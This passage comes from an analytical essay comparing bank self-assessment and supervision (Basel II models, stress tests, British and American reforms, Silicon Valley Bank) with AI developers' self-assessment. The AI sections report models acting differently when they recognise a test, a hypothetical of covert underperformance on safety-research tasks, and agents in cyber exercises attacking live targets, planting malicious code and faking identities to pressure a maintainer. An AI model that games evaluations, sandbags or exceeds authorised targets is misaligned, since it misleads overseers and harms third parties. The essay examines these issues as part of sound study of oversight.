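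The FSA rewarded candid firms with lighter supervision. There is a reasonable case for rewarding candour, because supervisors depend heavily on what firms tell them, but lighter supervision made it harder to find out whether a firm still deserved the reward.

The dividend also rested on the assumption that a bank's managers understood its risks. At the start of 2007, the monthly risk report to the RBS board covered past and current risks but not future ones. The bank's internal auditors later found that senior executives had often missed meetings of its risk committee, and that the committee had spent more time approving policies and reviewing old data than looking for new risks. RBS might therefore have misled its supervisors even if it had answered their questions honestly.

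### Banks' own models under Basel II

Basel II, which banks began to adopt in 2007, let large banks estimate the most important number in their own capital requirements, the chance that each borrower would default within a year. Under the earlier rules, a loan to a company generally had a risk weight of 100 per cent, so a bank needed £8 million of capital for a £100 million loan however safe the borrower was. Most banks stayed on a standard approach much like this under Basel II, but a bank could ask its supervisor for permission to use internal models to estimate the chance of default. Under an "advanced" version, it could also estimate how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted.

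The rule-makers kept control of the formula that turned these estimates into capital. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the steps. The formula first converts the chance of default in normal conditions into the chance in a terrible year, of the kind that should come once in a thousand. For a company with a 1 per cent chance in normal conditions, this is about 14 per cent. It then multiplies by the share of the loan that the bank would lose, say 45 per cent, and subtracts the loss that the bank expects in a normal year and should already have covered:

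(0.14 × 0.45) − (0.01 × 0.45) = 0.0585

For a loan with two and a half years to run, a further adjustment raises the result by about a quarter, to 7.4 per cent of the loan.

A bank that estimates a lower probability of default on a loan can hold less capital against it. The risk weights below come from *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a copy of a table in the Basel II rules. The last column shows the capital required for a £100 million loan under the 8 per cent minimum.

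| Bank's estimate of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 69.61% | £5.57m |
| 1.0% | 92.32% | £7.39m |
| 2.5% | 122.16% | £9.77m |
| 3.0% | 128.44% | £10.28m |

A bank needs £1.8 million less capital if it lowers its estimate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but only £0.5 million less if it lowers it from 3 per cent to 2.5 per cent. A bank that wanted to save capital would therefore gain most by lowering its estimates for borrowers that already looked safe.

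The Committee knew that banks had an incentive to minimise capital, so it required them to get a supervisor's approval to use a model. But a major bank might have dozens or even hundreds of models, so the FSA examined a few of the most important in depth and treated them as a guide to the rest. It attached conditions to every approval of the advanced approach, but the reviewers who later studied RBS knew of no outright rejection.

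The Committee also required that the formula set the capital for each loan without regard to what else the bank owned, because most banks and supervisors would have found the alternative too complex. The same property loan therefore needed as much capital at a bank that lent to every kind of business as at one that lent only on property. Supervisors were supposed to deal with concentrated lending separately.

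These credit models came too late to contribute much to the crisis that began in 2007. They are still useful evidence about self-assessment, because economists could later compare the banks' estimates with what their borrowers actually did.

### German banks' estimates

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) made this comparison using records of business loans that German banks reported to the central bank between 2008 and 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample adopted internal models, but they made about half of the loans.

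The banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. During the transition, they reported default estimates for all these loans, but an estimate affected a bank's required capital only if the loan had moved. Many companies borrowed from two or more of these banks. Researchers could therefore find cases where two banks estimated the same company's chance of default in the same year, but only one could reduce its required capital with a low estimate.

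The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 45 per cent lower than the ones that didn't. In the earlier example, a bank that reported 0.75 per cent instead of 1 per cent would need about a tenth less capital.

The lower estimates fell short of the actual default rate by about 0.8 percentage points on average, while the estimates for loans still awaiting approval showed no significant error. Yet the banks charged about 0.9 percentage points more interest on the loans with the lower estimates, which suggests that their loan officers knew these loans were riskier than the models estimated.

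Other explanations are possible. The banks did not choose at random which portfolios to move first, although they generally started where they had the most data, which should have made those estimates better. A bank could also charge higher interest because it faced little competition, so the interest rates alone are weak evidence. The researchers could also calculate those rates for only a minority of loans.

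Under the formula, a small change in the estimate saved the most capital when a borrower looked safe. If banks were trying to save capital, they should have understated defaults most for those borrowers, and the researchers found this pattern. Among borrowers that looked safe, estimates that affected capital understated defaults by about a percentage point more than estimates that did not, while there was no significant difference among borrowers that looked risky. Actual losses also exceeded the banks' estimates by more under the advanced approach, which let banks choose more of the numbers themselves.

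In the final version of the study, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) concluded that banks systematically underreported risk, and that banks with more to gain underreported it more. Such unequal underreporting ranks firms incorrectly by risk, as it did with Banks A and B. The banks underreported even though German supervisors had approved every model and had required banks to show that it had worked in internal use for at least three years. The study covers one country and five years, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

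### Who decides an AI model's tier

AI developers have more control over their company tiers than banks had over their capital requirements under Basel II. A bank supplied its own risk estimates, but the Basel Committee wrote the formula and a supervisor approved the bank's model. An AI developer defines the tiers in its own policy, chooses and runs most of the tests, and decides what the results mean.

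Under their 2025 policies, the main developers assessed their own risk. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviewed the test results and made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided, overseen by a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided together. Google DeepMind also left the decision to internal bodies.

A developer assessing its own model can reach an unwelcome conclusion. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model's cyber abilities met the "Critical" threshold in the company's own framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). OpenAI first gave access to a limited set of organisations. A company that cared only about a quick release would have had an incentive to find that the model fell just short of the threshold.

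Other results are more flattering. After its models broke into Hugging Face that summer, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also ran the test itself and published the result in the announcement of its new product. The result may be accurate, but customers and officials have to take much of it on trust.

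Developers also use their own models to investigate their own models. When Anthropic looked for more cases like its security-test incidents, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. People could not have read that many transcripts in a reasonable time. But if Claude shares blind spots with the models it was checking, as the research on correlated errors suggests it might, it could have missed some cases.

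#### What the law requires from outsiders

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but lets developers do the work themselves. Developers who follow the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test a model as well. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or if they made a real effort to find a qualified evaluator and failed. The Commission can also evaluate models itself, and has 36 staff to do so.

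California's law requires disclosure instead. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they use outside assessors, and state in each new model's report how far outsiders were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outsiders were involved. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a developer some reason not to report anything it knows is false. New York's law is similar.

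Some outside testing happens anyway. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute tested four frontier models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. The researchers had the models work as coding assistants inside an AI company, looked for sabotage of safety research, and found no confirmed cases. Such testing is more independent than a company's own, but before a release the developer has to agree to provide the model.

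### When the model affects its own test

Bank managers could make their records look better before an inspection, but the inspection didn't change how likely borrowers were to repay their mortgages. An AI model, however, can respond differently when its instructions or surroundings look like a test, so even an honest developer with a well-designed test can get a misleading result.

Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10 per cent of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the developer will record a failure rate of 2 per cent. If the next version is no safer but recognises 95 per cent of tests, the recorded rate will fall to 0.5 per cent, and the model will seem four times as safe. Running the same test another thousand times would make the recorded rate more precise, but it would still understate the failure rate in real tasks.

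Outside evaluators have this problem too. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had early access to GPT-6 Astra. The newsletter Transformer reported that statements about being in a test appeared much more often in Astra's written reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Apollo thought this made its own results less useful. This also makes Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's own test harder to interpret. The model may have become better at staying within its limits, at recognizing the test, or both.

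#### The AI Security Institute's accident

Bad behaviour in a test can also be hard to interpret, as an accident at the AI Security Institute shows. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute's technical paper on two cyber exercises in late July 2026. The institute found 19 cases, in 122 attempts, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026). Agents tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it.

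The models were doing cyber exercises with their safety filters off, so these figures are weak evidence of how often they would do such things in ordinary use. Comparing the figures with those for later models could also be difficult. A newer model might attack less often in the same exercises but state more often that it was being tested. The lower attack rate would be encouraging, but it wouldn't by itself show how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

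Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In the Irregular tests, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a real company was part of a simulation and continued its attack. A model that treats tests as harmless could therefore look worse in a test than in real use. Before adjusting a test result, an official would need to know whether it overstates or understates the model's risk, and this could differ between models.

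#### Covert underperformance

A model might also perform below its ability without disclosing it. In a hypothetical test, a developer gives a model two matched sets of coding tasks, describing one as safety research and the other as research to make AI more capable. The model completes 30 per cent of the first set and 50 per cent of the second.

The developer might struggle to find out why. If the model had openly refused some of the tasks, the developer would at least know that the score did not measure its ability.

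A developer that used only the tasks described as safety research would underestimate the model's ability at this work by two-fifths. A similar shortfall on a test of dangerous skills could put a model in too low a tier. A low score might raise this worry because it could partly reflect how the developer described the task. High scores, such as the cyber results that took Astra over OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, don't.

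### Whether outsiders know enough

Outsiders may still know too little to replace self-assessment. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and information, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. A rule prescribing an exact testing procedure would be easy to enforce, but it could soon be out of date and encourage developers to treat compliance as a formality. The paper therefore recommends starting mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier AI safe and secure, and probably adding more specific rules as knowledge improves.

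This sounds like the FSA's approach before 2007, but Schuett and colleagues attach two conditions. They assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, so they want regulators and third parties to closely oversee how developers apply the principles. They also want governments to build expertise urgently. The FSA had the principles but assigned far too few people to supervise its largest banks, and the regulatory dividend then reduced oversight further.

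More detailed rules would not necessarily have solved the FSA's problem. *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* points out that a regulator can rely heavily on firms' own management whatever kind of rulebook it has, and the FSA's detailed rules ran to several thousand pages. The paper also cites an argument by the legal scholar Robert Baldwin that negotiation suits firms that know their duties and mean to fulfil them, while clear-cut rules work better for ignorant or unwilling firms. A supervisor then has to work out which kind of firm it is dealing with, and by 2006 RBS had learned to appear well informed and willing to comply.

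Checking an assessment also takes less knowledge than producing one. Behn and colleagues checked German banks' risk estimates without needing to know the borrowers better than the banks did. They compared two banks' estimates for the same company, then looked at whether it defaulted. Officials could borrow the comparison step by having two teams test the same AI model separately. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. If two teams disagreed sharply, an official would know where to look more closely, even if they couldn't tell which team was right.

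Checking risk estimates against outcomes is much harder for frontier AI than for banking. Thousands of companies borrow and some default every year, so supervisors can soon compare a bank's estimates with actual defaults. No comparable record of AI catastrophes exists. Agreement between two teams' estimates would also be weak evidence that they were right if the teams used similar tests and the model recognised both as tests.

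Some findings will probably always have to come from developers. An outsider could test a model on two matched sets of tasks, but to see when a gap between the two sets of results first appeared, they would need versions of the model saved during training, which normally only the developer has. A regulator could require developers to report such findings without having the expertise to make them itself. It would still need some tests of its own, because otherwise a developer that looked for problems and reported them would seem more dangerous than one that never looked.

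## What bank supervisors changed after the crisis

Bank supervisors still rank firms by risk. Britain broke up the FSA in 2013 and gave bank supervision to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England. The PRA's method, as the Bank of England (2023) describes it, resembles ARROW in that firms that could do more damage, or that seem closer to failing, still get more attention.

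Most reforms after the crisis added to this ranking instead of replacing it. Regulators began testing large banks together and wrote capital rules that apply regardless of what a supervisor thinks of a particular bank.

They also adjusted the ranking. PRA supervisors now consider dangers outside the firm, such as a whole sector outsourcing work to the same few suppliers. The PRA sorts firms into four impact categories and recognises, in defining the lowest two, that small firms could disrupt the system if their whole sector got into difficulty. A supervisor who took this risk seriously before the crisis might have noticed a group like America's 44,000 mortgage brokers, but the definitions don't ensure that supervisors look for such groups.

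### Intensive supervision

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) began to reform its supervision in April 2008, a month after it published the Northern Rock audit. It called the new style "intensive supervision". The FSA said it hired 280 more staff and cut the longest gap between full reviews from three years to two. Supervisors were to check a bank's procedures and also ask whether its business model could last. If they thought its strategy too risky, they would be more willing to raise its capital requirement or intervene directly. When a bank proposed someone for a senior risk job, the FSA would check the person's technical skill as well as their honesty.

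Supervisors also began to compare many banks on a single issue. While the FSA was working out how to rescue banks in the winter of 2008–09, it found that the banks put significantly different values on similar trading assets. An official could not have discovered this from one bank's accounts. In a European Central Bank working paper on commercial property loans, Jo (2026) writes that on-site inspections go deep but cover only some banks, while office-based reviews of a single subject are less intrusive and cover far more.

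Britain has since relaxed part of this programme. According to the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) began moving larger firms from annual formal reviews to reviews every two years in March 2026. The FSA had set the same two-year interval for RBS. The PRA also planned to cut about 140 staff in 2026/27 and spend the savings on better data and technology. But supervisors will still meet firms regularly between reviews, and the longer interval is much less worrying if they keep asking about the business model at those meetings.

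### Bodies responsible for the whole system

Britain closed the "underlap" between the Bank of England and the FSA by creating the Financial Policy Committee, a Bank of England committee with a legal duty to reduce risks to the system as a whole. The PRA sends the committee information about individual firms, and the committee's view of wider dangers influences how supervisors judge those firms. The committee can make recommendations to the PRA and require it to comply or explain why not. It can also give the PRA orders about tools that the Treasury has specified.

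The United States created the Financial Stability Oversight Council through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main law in response to the crisis. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council, and most of the other voting members are heads of financial regulators. The council can't regulate banks itself, so if it sees a danger, it asks the responsible agency to act, or asks Congress if no agency has the authority. *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, reports that in 15 years the council used its formal power to recommend reforms to an agency only once, on money market funds in 2012. This count probably understates the council's influence, since regulators who meet regularly can agree informally. But the council's priorities change with the Treasury Secretary. Climate change, for example, went on and off its agenda under three successive secretaries.

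The European Systemic Risk Board is also weaker than the British committee. It can issue warnings and recommendations, but it can't give orders. Authorities that receive a recommendation must act on it or explain why they haven't.

The British design looks the best of the three, because the people who study the system can act on what they find. They could still be wrong, as the IMF was in 2006 when it studied the whole system and concluded that selling loans had made it safer. Turner's review therefore suggested inviting outside academics to challenge whatever most officials believed.

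### The American stress test of 2009

In February 2009 US supervisors began simultaneously testing the 19 largest bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which held two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system. Investors were not reassured by these companies' capital, even though *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), the Federal Reserve's account of the results, says that all 19 had met the minimum capital requirements at the end of 2008, many by a wide margin.

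The supervisors wrote two scenarios for the next two years, one that followed most economists' forecasts and one with a deeper and longer recession. Each bank estimated its losses and income in both, starting from ranges of loss rates that supervisors had given to all 19 banks. Supervisors then checked these estimates against their own benchmarks and changed the ones they disagreed with. They used the results to calculate how much capital each bank would have left at the end of 2010 in the worse scenario. One target was for each bank to have common equity, the ordinary shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, equal to at least 4 per cent of its risk-weighted assets.

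This calculation for two invented banks uses the middle of the supervisors' range for each type of loan. If the capital rules weight all mortgages at 50 per cent and business loans at 100 per cent, both banks have $70 billion of risk-weighted assets.

| | Bank A ($bn) | Bank B ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Prime mortgages | 60 | 40 |
| Subprime mortgages | 0 | 20 |
| Business loans | 40 | 40 |
| **Common equity at the start** | **6.0 (8.6%)** | **6.0 (8.6%)** |
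| Loss on prime mortgages (3.5%) | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Loss on subprime mortgages (24.5%) | 0 | 4.9 |
| Loss on business loans (6.5%) | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Income before losses | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| **Common equity at the end** | **5.3 (7.6%)** | **1.1 (1.6%)** |
| **Capital to raise** | **None** | **1.7** |

The two banks have the same capital ratio at the start, and only the scenario separates them.

Supervisors projected that the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion over two years in the worse scenario. About $455 billion of that would come from loans, which would lose 9.1 per cent of their value, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. Ten of the banks would fall short of the targets, by $185 billion in total. By the time the results came out in May, those ten had covered about $110 billion of the shortfall by selling assets, restructuring their capital and earning more than expected. They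 had a month to plan how to raise the remaining $75 billion and until early November to raise it. A bank that couldn't find private investors in time could apply to the Treasury for capital.

#### Publishing the results

Supervisors normally keep what they learn about a bank confidential. This time they published each bank's estimated losses, because investors could not tell which banks were in trouble and were avoiding most of them. Bernanke (2013), in *Stress Testing Banks*, called the test one of the critical turning points of the crisis because it gave investors credible information about the losses to come. He chaired the Federal Reserve during the test, so he was partly judging his own work. But *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing*, a comparison of tests in several countries, also found that publication halted and then reversed a two-year slide in investors' confidence in American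 banks.

Government support deserves some of the credit along with the test. The government had already put capital into the banks, guaranteed some of their debts and lent them a lot of money. Its offer to cover any remaining shortfall also made the results safer to publish, since news of a shortfall that nobody could cover might have started a run.

Publishing stress test results helps only when investors have good reason to believe them. European regulators published their own results in July 2010, and Ireland's two largest banks passed. That November, Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

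### Testing banks against the same scenario

A stress test can account for correlated failure, which ARROW's formula could not. Supervisors assume that wholesale lending has frozen and work out which banks survive, without having to estimate the chance of a freeze. Testing the ten invented banks with the shared weakness this way would have shown about nine failing together, however unlikely supervisors thought the freeze was. Supervisors could then add up the shortfalls and ask whether investors could fill them all at once.

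The Federal Reserve made stress tests a regular part of supervision. In 2009 it had to rely on the banks' own estimates as a starting point. By 2013 it had more than 40 models of its own and data on over 350 million consumer loans, so it depended much less on their estimates. The 18 large banks in the 2013 test had common equity of 11.3 per cent of risk-weighted assets, up from 5.6 per cent at the end of 2008. Bernanke gave the tests some of the credit for the banks' greater resilience. International capital rules were also getting stricter, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from the tests.

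The method depends on supervisors thinking of the right scenario, and Bernanke acknowledged that no set of scenarios could cover every risk. Simple tests also handle common exposure better than contagion. In the worked example, Bank B's losses do not affect Bank A, though in a real crisis B might start a fire sale that lowers the value of A's assets.

#### Gaming and sameness

If banks know how supervisors will calculate losses, they can choose assets that do well in the calculation. Suppose Bank B learns that the test assumes losses of 24.5 per cent on subprime mortgages but only 6.5 per cent on all business loans. It could replace its subprime mortgages with high-interest loans to shaky companies and pass easily without being any safer.

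The Federal Reserve did not publish its models in full, and bankers complained that they faced a "black box". They had a point, because a bank can't plan its capital well if it can't predict what supervisors will require. Bernanke agreed that banks should understand roughly how the models worked, but he worried that full disclosure would lead them to drop their own models and copy the official ones. Every model has blind spots, and he warned that a "model monoculture" could suffer "a single, common failure".

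Repeating the same stress scenario creates a problem close to the regulator's dilemma. If the scenario were a housing crash every year, every bank would have a reason to sell mortgages and buy the assets that did well in that scenario. Supervisors can reduce this danger by changing the scenario each year. The Federal Reserve also required banks to write and run scenarios based on their own risks. If a bank's results differ greatly from the supervisors', both can investigate why. These measures are good if supervisors keep applying them, but a test that changes little from year to year loses much of its value, even if banks always pass it.

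### Capital rules that don't depend on a score

#### The countercyclical buffer

The countercyclical buffer is meant to restrain all banks together during a credit boom. Officials make every bank keep extra capital when credit is growing fast, and let banks use it when trouble comes. The rate is usually between zero and 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets. A bank with £50 billion of these assets, all in one country, must keep an extra £1 billion if that country's rate is 2 per cent. If officials cut the rate to zero, the bank can use the £1 billion to absorb losses that might otherwise have forced it to cut lending.

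In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, Britain's Financial Policy Committee cut the countercyclical capital buffer from 1 per cent to zero. This buffer is extra capital that banks build up in good times and regulators can release in a downturn. The Federal Reserve had a similar tool but had kept its rate at zero throughout the 2010s, so it had nothing to release. British banks went on lending, but the government was also guaranteeing many of the loans, so it is hard to tell how much the cut contributed.

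The buffer is only useful if officials raise it in good years, when profitable banks are hard to convince, as Mervyn King described. But officials don't have to single out one bank.

#### The surcharge for globally important banks

Since the crisis, the largest international banks have had to hold more capital because of the damage their failure would do. The Basel Committee scores them in five equally weighted categories. A bank's score in each category is based on its share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks, with each 1 per cent worth 100 points.

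| Category | Invented bank's share | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3.0% | 300 |
| Cross-border business | 4.0% | 400 |
| Lending, borrowing and other links with financial firms | 2.5% | 250 |
| Services that are hard to replace, such as payments | 2.0% | 200 |
| Complexity, including derivatives | 3.5% | 350 |
| **Average** | **3.0%** | **300** |

The surcharge begins at 130 points and rises in steps of 100 points.

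| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

The invented bank must therefore hold extra capital equal to 1.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, or £7.5 billion if those assets total £500 billion. This requirement compensates for the greater harm that some banks' failures do, and gives the bank a reason to become smaller or simpler. A bank at 232 points could save £2.5 billion of capital by reducing its score to 229, perhaps by cancelling some derivatives shortly before its reporting date.

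Size makes up only a fifth of the score, which is an improvement on measuring impact mainly by a bank's assets. A firm like the Australian insurer HIH, on which half the country's builders depended, might get points for being hard to replace. But the score is relative, so if every bank in the sample doubled its derivatives, all the scores would stay the same, although the system would probably be more dangerous.

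#### The leverage ratio

Regulators kept banks' internal models but added a limit that the models can't affect. The leverage ratio requires a bank's capital to be at least 3 per cent of its total exposures, regardless of how safe each asset seems. Those exposures include many commitments that don't appear on the bank's balance sheet.

Suppose a bank has £100 billion of assets and its models give an average risk weight of 15 per cent. If it must hold capital equal to 7 per cent of the weighted total, it needs £1.05 billion, and its assets can be 95 times its capital. The leverage ratio requires £3 billion, which limits assets to about 33 times capital. If the bank's staff understate the risks so that the average weight falls to 12 per cent, the risk-based requirement drops to £840 million, but the bank still needs £3 billion. Under a leverage ratio, banks like those in the German study would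 have had much less to gain from optimistic estimates.

The ratio requires a bank to hold as much capital for a government bond as for a loan to a struggling property developer. If it were the only rule, banks would have a reason to prefer the developer, who pays more interest, so regulators use it as a backstop behind the risk-weighted rules. In 2017, an international agreement also limited how far a bank's models could reduce its risk-weighted total below the standard calculation.

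#### What the new rules would have meant for RBS

The case of RBS gives a rough idea of how much difference the new capital rules make. A bank like RBS now faces a 9.5 per cent requirement, made up of a 4.5 per cent minimum, a 2.5 per cent buffer for all banks and a 2.5 per cent surcharge. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) concluded that if these standards had been in force, RBS could not have paid dividends at any time from 2005 onwards or launched its bid for ABN AMRO. In practice, RBS would have complied by raising capital or growing more slowly, and either would have left it stronger. The rules would have had this effect even if supervisors had still given RBS a middling score. The FSA also recommended that major bank takeovers should need formal approval, so that supervisors could no longer put off examining one until the following year's review.

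### Stages of intervention

The PRA tries to prevent delays like the FSA's over RBS's property lending. It puts every firm in one of five stages, according to how close supervisors think it is to failing.

| Stage | Supervisors' judgement | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low risk | Continue normal supervision |
| 2 | Moderate risk | Demand more information and set a deadline for fixing problems |
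| 3 | Likely trouble unless the firm acts | Require new managers, restrict dividends or growth, and raise capital or liquidity requirements |
| 4 | Imminent risk of failure | Make the firm carry out its recovery plan quickly, for example by selling assets or itself |
| 5 | Failed | Wind the firm up or use special legal powers to keep its essential services running |

The stage depends only on how close the firm is to failure, so supervisors don't multiply it by impact. A small bank in serious trouble can't look safe merely because it is small. But as with Australia's system, supervisors must first decide that something is wrong. Under this system, supervisors who thought a freeze in wholesale lending almost impossible could have left Northern Rock in stage 1 until the summer of 2007.

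The PRA doesn't routinely tell the public, or even the firm, which stage the firm is in. In calm times, news that supervisors had moved one bank to stage 3 could cause the run they were trying to prevent. American supervisors did publish stress test results in 2009, but investors already feared the worst then.

### Planning for a bank to fail

Supervisors may also act late because they fear what will happen if a large bank fails. Resolution plans are meant to make failure manageable. The plan for a large bank usually involves a "bail-in", in which the authorities make some of the bank's lenders bear losses.

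Suppose a bank has £100 million of assets, funded by £85 million of deposits and other ordinary debts, £10 million of long-term bonds that investors bought knowing they might lose money, and £5 million of capital. If it loses £8 million, it has £92 million of assets and £95 million of debts, so it is insolvent. In a bail-in, the authorities wipe out the shareholders and turn the £10 million of bonds into new shares. The bank then owes £85 million and has £7 million of capital. Depositors lose nothing, and the bank can open the next morning.

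In Britain, large banks must assess whether their plans would work, and the Bank of England publishes its own view of each one every two years. If it finds a serious obstacle, the bank concerned has four months to propose a solution, after which the Bank of England can order changes. Small banks that fail go through a special form of insolvency instead. They must keep a single record of each customer's deposits so that the deposit insurer can pay most people within seven days. With this system, Northern Rock's savers would have had much less reason to queue to withdraw their money.

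Resolution plans can still fail when authorities need them. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities had a plan for Credit Suisse, a globally important bank that had met its capital requirements throughout. They judged the plan too risky to use during a panic and instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with large public guarantees. The planning may have given the authorities a better fallback, but they were still not confident enough to let such a bank fail without public support.

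### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

In *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), Correia, Luck and Verner note that the effectiveness of supervision is still hotly debated. Critics say that supervisors fail to see risks, or see them but delay acting. Comparing countries can't settle the debate, because countries with different supervisors also have different rules. Several economists have instead compared banks that faced the same rules but different amounts of supervision.

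One of the clearest cases of weakened supervision began in 1983, when the office that supervised savings banks, or thrifts, in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly for better transport links. Most of the supervisory staff resigned rather than move, and only two of the 11 employees who went to Dallas supervised thrifts. Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared thrifts in these states with others under identical federal rules. The less supervised thrifts raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by as much as 5 percentage points. The increase stopped after emergency examiners arrived two years after the move, but more of these thrifts went on to fail, and their failures cost the deposit insurer more.

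Five percentage points is a lot for a thinly capitalised bank. A hypothetical thrift with capital equal to 3 per cent of its assets would lose a third of that capital if it lost a fifth of the extra investments, or 1 per cent of its assets.

Kandrac and Schlusche found no evidence that falling oil prices, which also hurt Texas in the 1980s, explained the extra risk-taking. Similar commercial banks in the same states had a different supervisor and showed no such pattern. This is strong evidence that removing most supervision is dangerous, but weaker evidence on whether a bank with 20 supervisors would benefit from one more.

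Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, come closer to answering that question. The Federal Reserve divides the United States into 12 districts, and its supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each. A bank that is among the largest in its district therefore gets more attention than a very similar bank in a district with larger banks. Hirtle and colleagues matched such banks and found that the share of bad loans in their lending was 15 to 25 per cent lower at those with more attention. They estimated that 20 per cent more supervisory hours made a bank's earnings 9 to 10 per cent less volatile, which lowered its risk of failure about as much as raising its capital ratio by 1.5 to 2 percentage points would. The closely supervised banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

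The matching can't account for every other difference between the banks, such as how much competition they faced. The researchers in both studies also worked for the Federal Reserve, which has an interest in showing that supervision works. But the studies reached similar conclusions using very different methods, which makes them more convincing together.

Closer supervision can hurt borrowers. *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision* (2025), a study of new supervisory technology, found that affected banks tightened their lending, which had small effects on their less creditworthy business customers. It attributes this to "moral suasion", meaning supervisors influenced banks without formally ordering them to change.

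Moving supervisors from one bank to another also has a drawback. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, used the working hours of Federal Reserve supervisors to estimate how supervision affects risk, and they too found that it lowers risk. After 2008 the Federal Reserve moved staff time towards larger banks, which raised the average risk across all banks. The move may still have been right, because the danger to the financial system can fall even when average risk rises. But the reforms sharpened the old trade-off between supervising large banks and small ones, which a supervisor with a fixed number of staff can't avoid.

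These studies mostly measure the risk of individual banks, but the worst failure before 2008 was missing the risks that banks shared. Hirtle and colleagues offer some encouragement, because they found that banks that received more supervisory attention were also less sensitive to downturns in their industry. But they suggest that supervisors may improve banks partly by spreading the best practices they see at other banks. This helps when the practices are good, but it could also make banks more alike.

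### Business that moves outside banks

Stricter rules for banks give other firms an advantage, because a fund or finance company may need less capital to make the same loan. According to the Financial Stability Board, about half of the world's financial assets are held outside banks. Some of this business would have grown even without the stricter rules, and a loss at a pension fund can do less harm than the same loss at a highly leveraged bank. But many of the problems at AIG could recur at a firm that no bank supervisor oversees.

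American lawmakers had AIG in mind when they let the Financial Stability Oversight Council put non-banks under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The council designated four firms, including AIG, and by 2018 none were still designated. GE Capital secured its release by selling much of its business and becoming less dangerous, which is how the power should work. Another firm, the insurer MetLife, won its release in court. The Congressional Research Service points out that new council members can also reverse an earlier designation even when nothing at the firm has changed.

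Britain had a serious non-bank crisis in September 2022. Many pension funds had borrowed against government bonds. When bond prices fell sharply, the funds had to sell bonds to meet demands for cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral. Bank capital rules could not have prevented the crisis, because the forced sellers were not banks.

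The Bank of England later ran a stress test on about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms, asking each what it would do in a sudden market shock. Some of the funds expected to borrow more from their banks, but the banks did not plan to lend them more in the same shock.

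## Silicon Valley Bank and the return of lighter tiers

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served mostly technology and life sciences companies, failed on 10 March 2023. It had about $212 billion of assets, and its capital had exceeded the requirements every year since 2017. Its failure is a fair test of the reforms that American lawmakers and regulators made after 2008, although Congress and the Federal Reserve had loosened them for banks of this size a few years earlier.

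### The 2018 law and the 2019 tiers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion of assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Fed decide which standards to apply to companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion. Supporters thought it wasteful to treat a regional lender much like a global bank.

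The Fed's 2019 rules then sorted banks into four categories based on size and on measures such as cross-border business and short-term wholesale funding. The eight American banks that regulators considered globally important kept the full standards. SVB eventually entered Category IV, the lightest.

The Federal Reserve later compared the rules that applied to SVB with those it would have faced without the changes.

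| Requirement | Without the changes | What applied to SVB |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve stress test | Every year from 2020 | First test due in 2024 |
| Stress tests run by the bank under Fed rules | Twice a year | None required after 2018 |
| Enough liquid assets for a 30-day crisis | Full requirement | 70 per cent version, due in late 2023 |
| Bank's own test of its cash needs | Monthly | Quarterly, from the third quarter of 2022 |
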